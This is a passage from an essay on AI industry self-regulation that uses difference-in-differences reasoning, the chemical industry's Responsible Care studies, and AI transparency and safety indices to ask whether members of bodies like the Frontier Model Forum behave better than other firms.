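Industry standards can also prepare the way for law. The US government obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023. Crowell & Moring reports that states have since required transparency plans and incident reports, and that Illinois has required safety audits. California has begun to set up a process for validating AI auditors. The promises evidently did not prevent these state laws, though they may have made federal laws seem less urgent.

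Khan describes self-regulation by large technology companies as "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She fears that a private body would be too weak to restrain its founders. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, fears that established companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. SAFA could justify both fears if it set demanding standards for newcomers and had no means of punishing the three companies that fund it.

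A weakly policed label may also attract the companies that least deserve it. Researchers have studied this danger in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. FINRA and INPO could rely on more than their members' goodwill, so neither shows that a safety body can work alone. INPO is the more encouraging example for AI because it built a respected inspection system without a law compelling membership, although a federal agency could already close any plant in its industry.

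Without such an agency, SAFA could still do useful work where members can comply easily or benefit directly, such as defining a reportable incident or setting qualifications for auditors. It would be least reliable when a safety test threatened an important release. Its founders could prepare for that case by writing contracts that let auditors report serious, unresolved dangers to the government's testing centre. The centre can't stop a release on its own authority, but officials would at least learn of the danger without relying on the company that wanted to sell the model.

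## Measuring whether members behave better than other firms

Members of an AI safety initiative often score better on safety than other companies, but that alone doesn't show that joining helped. The companies that joined may have been more careful to begin with, which would be a selection effect. To distinguish this from a membership effect, meaning a change in conduct caused by joining, an analyst needs scores from before and after the members joined, for both members and non-members.

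### A subtraction and its assumption

Imagine that an assessor scores companies' safety practices out of 100 a year before an initiative begins, and again two years after.

| Companies | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that joined | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Those that stayed out | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| Gap between the groups | 20 | 25 | +5 |

The members finish 25 points ahead, but they already led by 20 before they joined. Those 20 points are the selection effect. The remaining 5 are the estimated membership effect:

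(72 − 60) − (47 − 40) = 12 − 7 = 5

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the initiative both groups would have improved by the same 7 points. Nobody can observe this, so analysts check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If a new law applied only to the largest developers, and most of them were members, members might have gained 12 points even without the initiative, in which case the true effect of joining would be zero.

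The date of the first score also matters, because applicants to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have to publish safety guidelines before they join. A score taken on the day of entry would include that improvement, which would then be mistaken for selection. Non-members can also copy an initiative's published guidance. If they improve as a result, subtracting their change from the members' change makes the initiative look less useful than it is.

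### Pollution under Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a much longer record to examine. Its American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. But they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

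King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government, gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Of the firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

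Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known firms. The well-known firms had a reputation to protect, and the dirtier ones may have wanted membership to shield them from criticism. Because of this selection effect, simply comparing members' emissions with those of other firms would have made the programme look worse than it was.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the launch. Once the programme began, the annual rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members, so the estimated membership effect was roughly −9 points. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the programme. They had been cutting emissions at similar rates before 1990, which supports that assumption, although the data covered only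 three of those years.

A second test, limited to 1990–1996, gave less clear results. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the model controlled for each firm's lasting characteristics. That estimate was based only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not help members improve than that it made them worse.

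There are two reasons to be cautious even about that finding. Members may have counted their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox themselves also suggest that the programme may have helped by directing public attention to the firms outside it. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. If Responsible Care pushed non-members to clean up, comparing members with them would make that public benefit look like a failure of the programme.

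### Expulsion, audits and accidents

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes to examine whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins. Firms that polluted more than their peers tended to join programmes without explicit sanctions, but not those where the association was willing to expel members. This finding is about which firms join, so it doesn't show that the threat of expulsion made any firm pollute less. The sample is also small, and an association willing to expel members may differ from the others in many ways. Nash observes that associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted, so the programmes are an unusual group.

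Later studies of Responsible Care had mixed results. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two papers in 2013 using data from 1988 to 2001. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

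The accident study dealt with selection differently. Pressure from pollution regulators made a firm more likely to join, but should not in itself have affected accidents at a particular plant. The study used that pressure to isolate differences in membership that were unrelated to how safe a plant already was. If the pressure also made managers more careful about accidents, the estimate would be too favourable to membership.

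A programme can plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys the owner's plant and injures its workers, but *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the industry as a whole. An AI safety body might likewise do more to prevent the theft of its members' models than to prevent harm to outsiders. An evaluation that measured only one of these would be misleading.

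Outside audits may also help. Potoski and Prakash found that plants certified under ISO 14001, which requires such audits, reduced their emissions more than comparable plants did. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's original codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The Responsible Care results above predate that reform, so they don't show how well the audited version worked. Research may have contributed to the change. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme.

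### Promises to the White House

No study of AI developers has followed members and non-members in this way. The closest substitute compares companies after they made the same promises. In July 2023, seven developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest,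 at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FMF members | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other companies | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

In these figures, FMF membership and early signing both seem to go with better performance, but this is largely one finding because six of the seven July signatories belong to the FMF. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. Early signing evidently didn't guarantee a high score, though Inflection is a poor test because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024.

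A small part of the FMF members' lead comes from credit for membership itself. One indicator measures whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information on risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded it largely for FMF membership. Without that indicator, the gap would shrink from about 34 points to 32.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better. This selection explanation is reasonable because the White House approached the leading developers first, and those companies had the most staff to test models and write reports. No equivalent scores exist from before July 2023, so nobody can tell how much of the gap in scores already existed.

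The scores also measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Most of the companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft, but a company could protect its weights well and still score zero because it had published nothing about how. Other scores overstate what companies do. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, but several of them got it automatically because they didn't make models that generate either.

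### What the Seoul signatories published

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the companies that had done so. All six FMF members appear on the list, compared with four of the other ten original signatories: Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI.

The publication dates of the companies' frameworks help to separate selection from the effect of the Seoul pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the pledge, so it can't have caused them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs within weeks of the Paris deadline, which suggests that the pledge at least led them to publish sooner. This is some of the best available evidence that joining an AI initiative changed what a company did. But it concerns the Seoul pledge, not the FMF, and the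 change was the publication of a document.

Some signatories hadn't complied more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, had no published framework. The index's reviewers also urged Mistral AI to publish a full framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign at Seoul, had no published framework either.

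The existing frameworks have become more detailed, but not always stricter. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all FMF members, had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Checking only whether each company had a framework would have missed this change.

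### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

FMF members did much worse in a broader assessment of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover how people use it. Two researchers scored every indicator for every company and agreed on 89 per cent before discussing the rest.

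IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Five FMF members came in the middle, with scores from 31 for Meta to 46 for Anthropic. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The sixth FMF member, Microsoft, declined to take part in the index.

Members had a lower mean score than the other eight companies (about 38, compared with 42) but a higher median (39, compared with 29). High scores from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs raise the non-members' mean.

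Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The members disclosed less than other companies about how they build models and slightly more about how people may use them. This fits the explanation, because a large company loses little by publishing a usage policy, whereas details of its training data might help competitors or people suing it over copyright. The researchers know of no evidence that the FMF coordinates its members' disclosures. The five companies are also rich and prominent, and mostly keep their models' weights private, so they would probably have scored alike even if the FMF had never existed.

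Amazon and Meta allow a rough before-and-after comparison because they joined the FMF between the first edition of the index in 2023 and the third in 2025. Amazon's score rose from 12 to 39 and Meta's fell from 54 to 31, an average gain of 2 points. AI21 Labs, the only company outside the FMF that appears in all three editions, gained 41. Subtracting its gain from that average gives a membership effect of −39 points, which is not credible because it rests on three companies and only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions.

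The EU code of practice is a clearer case of selection. Its eight signatories in the index, counting xAI as one, scored 11.2 points more on average than the five non-signatories. But the code appeared midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues think it did not affect how much companies disclosed. If they are right, the whole gap existed before signing could have had an effect.

Without IBM, the 11-point gap falls to about 4 points. The gap could also partly reflect how much effort each company put into answering the researchers' first draft of its scores, since companies gained almost 10 points on average by responding.

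### The latest safety index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety more directly than the transparency index does. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta came fourth, so the four FMF members took the top four places, ahead of Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

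This neat division is recent. In the December 2025 edition, Meta was sixth and xAI fourth. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed Meta among the companies with some of the worst grades. Meta had belonged to the FMF for a year and a half by then, so membership alone doesn't explain its later rise. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. The FMF's guidance on such frameworks may have helped, but so may approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

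The three leading companies received their best grades for sharing information, a B+ and two B-minuses. For existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of far more capable systems, they received two D-pluses and a D, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The experts used test results and a company survey as well as published policies, so the index measures more than disclosure. But a company that answers the survey and publishes more gives the experts more to credit. The institute also reports that public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverge from how those companies act.

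### The data that would settle it

King and Lenox could study pollution because federal law required plants above a certain size to report their emissions, whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. An equivalent study of AI would need the same facts about members and non-members, from several years before and after entry. The most useful facts would concern conduct:

- how many attacks get past a model's safeguards when outsiders run the same tests on every company
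- how many days a company takes to fix a weakness after a warning
- whether it finished its promised tests before each release
- how often its systems cause serious incidents, relative to how widely people use them

Laboratory tests such as FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreaks already provide some of the first kind of evidence. State laws that require incident reports might eventually provide the last kind, if officials publish comparable figures. Companies would have to disclose the rest or let an auditor record it.

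The choice of comparison companies matters as much as the measure. An analyst can learn little from a small start-up about how Google would have behaved outside the FMF. Applicants that narrowly missed the FMF's capability threshold would be a better match for those that narrowly passed it. Eligible companies that joined a year or two later would also be a better comparison, for the period before they joined. Researchers would need the FMF's record of applications and decisions to use either group.

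Even with perfect data, an analyst would have too few companies to compare. Suppose the analyst compares six members with six similar non-members, and each company's change in score typically differs from its group's average change by 10 points. The estimated effect would have to be at least about 13 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. To detect the 5-point effect in the example at the start of this section, the analyst would need more than 30 companies in each group, but far fewer than 60 developers build frontier models.

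Researchers can partly get around this by following individual warnings instead of average scores. If the FMF recorded when each warning arrived, whether the recipient already knew of the weakness, and when the recipient fixed it, an outsider could count the fixes that probably would not have happened without the FMF. Six companies could generate hundreds of such cases in a few years. The FMF could let an independent researcher see the records in confidence and publish only the totals.
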